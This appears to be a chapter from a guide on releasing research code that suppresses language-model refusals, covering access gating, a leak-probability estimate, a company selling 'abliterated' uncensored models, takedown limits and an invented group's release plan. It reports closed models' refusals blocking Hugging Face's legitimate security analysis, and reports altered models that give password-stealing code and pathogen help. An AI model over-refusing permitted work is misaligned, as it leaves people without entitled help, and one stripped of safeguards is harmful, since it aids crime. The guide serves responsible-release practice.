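### Four ways to control access

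A GitHub repository is either public or private, and only people the owner invites can open a private one. Hugging Face also lets authors put a model behind an access gate, though anyone can download most models there without an account.

| Control | What users must do | Whom it stops | Cost to independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through conditions | Log in, share contact details and accept terms | People unwilling to create an account | Some privacy |
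| Manual approval | Explain their purpose and wait | People without a plausible reason | Delay, and possibly an unexplained refusal |
| Verified affiliation | Prove that they belong to an approved organisation | Most impostors | Exclusion, if they have no affiliation |
| Hosted access | Send requests to a machine the team controls | People who want their own copy, and users the team blocks | Experiments the service doesn't support |

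Click-through is the default for gated models. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, any user who shares the requested personal information gets access automatically. Authors can add questions. In Hugging Face's example, users must give their company and country and promise non-commercial use. Nobody checks the answers, so a determined criminal can lie. The gate still deters some casual users, and the team gets a list of accounts to contact if it finds a serious mistake.

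With manual approval, the author decides on each request. Hugging Face grants access to individuals rather than organisations, which helps the author know who has a copy but means that every member of a laboratory must apply. The author also has to judge strangers from a few lines of text. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user named hallowheart asked for another chance after being refused access to one of Meta's image models. The user gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology and a non-commercial research purpose, and asked whether more information would help. The refusal may have been justified, but the post doesn't include a reason for it, and applicants who aren't told the reason can't correct the problem.

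Verifying affiliation makes lying harder. A university email address is weak evidence because students and former staff may have one, so a careful team would also contact a supervisor or check published work. Independent researchers may have neither a supervisor nor an institution. A fairer rule would let them provide a reference from someone in the field, though this still favours people who already have contacts there.

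The same problem would arise if platforms verified everyone who uploads models. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, a French report from November 2026, describes this as a possible response to repeated attacks on AI platforms, but notes that it would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Irene Solaiman, who led the 2019 report on GPT-2's staged release and now heads public policy at Hugging Face, fears that open-source AI will become less open just as it has won wide public support. Hugging Face has instead expanded its monitoring, though she acknowledges that not every platform can afford to do so.

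*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that companies give a model's dual-use answers only to users with verified credentials. A virologist might receive details that the same model would withhold from an anonymous user. This could reduce both needless refusals and harmful answers. But the company must control the running model, because it can't reliably check the credentials of people who run downloaded weights. A team releasing interpretability code can copy only the general idea of matching access to a person's verified need.

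Approval also becomes less useful as the number of recipients grows, because any of them could leak the file. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% for 10 recipients, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, and recipients in the same laboratory aren't really independent. Still, a team can reasonably hope that the file will stay private if it expects five requests, but should assume that it will eventually become public if it expects hundreds.

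Hosted access avoids this problem because nobody receives the file. For an experiment on refusal, the service could accept a reader's prompts and return only whether the model refused. The reader could then test the claim on new prompts, but would have to trust that the server was running the experiment in the paper. The team would also have to pay for the server and keep it secure.

A public demonstration that returns full answers is much riskier, partly because its owner can't choose the audience. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, put an image-editing application on Hugging Face that recorded requests without producing images. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the application received 1,081 submissions in a week, 73% of them sexual, although AI Forensics hadn't labelled it for adult use. People may want different things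 from a language model, but a research group shouldn't assume that only researchers will find its demonstration. AI Forensics also found that only 3% of the applications it audited moderated their output.

### Selling access to altered models

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells hosted access to altered open-weight models through Abliteration.ai, which customers can use in a browser or through an API. It launched a version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*).

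The company argues that cybersecurity defenders need models that will imitate attackers. Its co-founder, Devon, wants defenders to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The service's creator also complained in a Product Hunt launch post that refusals are unpredictable because a small change to a request can change the outcome.

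Hugging Face's own experience supports the argument about defenders by showing that refusals can obstruct legitimate security work. After OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, its security team tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of a talk by co-founder Thomas Wolf, the team switched to an open model that it could adapt and run on its own systems. The team therefore didn't have to buy access to an altered model, and it kept sensitive evidence inside the company. SC Media similarly found that some security firms value altered models while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

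Critics think the service will mostly make crime easier. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation. In a test by the news site TechCrunch, the service agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*). The company launched the cheaper version on 23 October, days after researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

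The operator of a hosted service can normally detect misuse, but Abliteration has given up much of that ability. The company promises on its product page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, to retain no inputs or outputs. SC Media reported that the company had not yet introduced robust identity verification, though it was working on measures to prevent violence. Abliteration can still block customers, but without records it may struggle to identify which ones it should block. It also sells a gateway with usage limits and audit logs, and lets customers add their own safeguards. These tools help businesses supervise their staff, but criminals have no reason to turn them on.

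The privacy policy has a legitimate purpose, because security firms may not want a supplier to keep details of their clients' weaknesses. The company could protect this information and still check who its customers are. Identity checks would exclude some honest people who need anonymity. But the case for checks is stronger here than for a download that many people already have, because the service offers a dangerous capability to people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large altered model themselves.

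### Whether removal works

Image models provide the clearest evidence of what happens after a platform bans something popular. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people in 2025, but archivists had saved copies, which they uploaded to Hugging Face. They also built a separate website where users could enter a deleted model's name, old address or hash and get links to the new copies, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

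The hash could also have helped platforms block the file. A platform that keeps the hashes of banned files can recognise an exact copy when someone uploads it again, but people can avoid this check by altering the file first.

Removals after press reports have also been incomplete. A June 2026 investigation by the AI news site Transformer, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that Hugging Face had deleted some of the tools identified in earlier reports but still hosted many others. Most of the users from the earlier investigation apparently still had accounts. This is evidence of weak enforcement, but it doesn't show how well removal would work if a platform also closed accounts and searched for copies.

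Altered language models should be even easier to replace than the Civitai models. Making an image model of a particular person requires pictures of that person and further training, but anyone with the original open-weight language model can use Heretic to make another altered copy. Removing altered copies may therefore help most when the original model is new and can't yet be altered with existing tools, and least when it is old and already has hundreds of altered copies.

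A ban can still reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this differs from distributing ready-made models to everyone. The Civitai archive is consistent with his view: it shows that people who went looking could find copies, but nobody has counted those who gave up. A ban that only makes people search harder may be worthwhile if it does little to hinder honest users. In refusal research it would hinder them somewhat, because some researchers use altered models to test safeguards.

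### What a team can do after release

A team that finds a mistake in its code should publish a corrected version with a short explanation, and keep a record of which version produced the figures in the paper. If the mistake makes the code more dangerous than the team intended, the team also has to remove the faulty version from the repository's history or take down the repository. Git, the system that GitHub uses to track changes, keeps old versions of files even after someone deletes them.

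Restricting access after release does not remove existing copies. On GitHub, people can make their own copy of a public repository, known as a fork, and forks survive if the owner deletes the original or makes it private. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, also collects public code automatically. On Hugging Face, an author can add a gate to an open model, but the gate affects only new downloads. There may be no copies in the first hours after release, so at that stage it is more important to restrict access quickly than thoroughly.

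Withdrawing the code also makes the paper harder to check, so the team should keep a private copy for people who need to verify the result. The team should also explain at the old address that it has withdrawn the code, why, and whom to contact. Otherwise, readers won't know whether the code was withdrawn for safety reasons or the link is broken.

Someone also has to read messages sent to the address in SECURITY.md. These may include reports of misuse, complaints about a fork, and requests for help running the code. If someone reports misuse, the team can save the message, check whether its code was involved, tell the model's developer and refer a possible crime to the police, but it usually can't stop the person responsible. Messages about sexual images of children need the same care as reports to developers, so the team should contact the authorities and forward nothing.

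Ordinary maintenance can increase the risk without anyone treating it as a release decision. If a team accepts a stranger's small change that makes the code work on a new model, the team has published a tool for that model. Helping someone adapt the code in a public discussion has the same effect. A team that doesn't have time to assess such requests can make the repository read-only, so that readers can still copy the code but nobody can propose changes to it. The code will gradually stop working with newer software, but readers can still repeat the experiment if the team has listed the exact software versions it used.

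### The invented group's hosts

The group puts the public code, results table, prompts and computed data in one GitHub repository. It doesn't make an installable package or an online demonstration, because readers can check the paper without them. The README has a mild example and a rule that the group must review the risk again before adding support for other models.

The group also puts the results table and analysis code in a permanent research archive, but leaves out the intervention code. If it later has to withdraw that code, readers will still be able to check every published figure. Archiving everything would be better for reproducibility, and a referee might prefer it, but the group decides that being able to remove the intervention code from its own page matters more, even though other people may keep copies.

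The withheld code for Model E stays in encrypted university storage. The student suggests a gated page on Hugging Face with manual approval, which would save the group from handling emails. The supervisor worries that the page would advertise the code and attract far more requests than two people could assess. They agree to describe the request procedure in the README instead. The supervisor and one of the outside reviewers will decide each request within two weeks and give a reason if they refuse. Applicants don't need an affiliation, but they do need a reference from someone whose work the group can check. If the group turns someone down, it offers to run a limited number of ordinary prompts for them and report how often Model E refused before and after the intervention.

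Three weeks after publication, a stranger writes to the group about a fork that reportedly works on Model E. The supervisor tests it on an offline computer and finds that it suppresses most refusals but damages the model's writing. The fork's owner had to rewrite a large part of the code, so the sentence in the ethics statement about the public version is still true.

The group asks the owner to take the fork down, and the owner declines. The group's Apache licence allows the fork, and GitHub's rules probably do too. The group tells the developer of Model E the same day and notes in the README, without linking to the fork, that others have adapted the method. It also brings forward its review of the withheld code, which would now add less to what is public than it would have a month ago. It can't release that code yet, because its promise to give the developer three months still holds.
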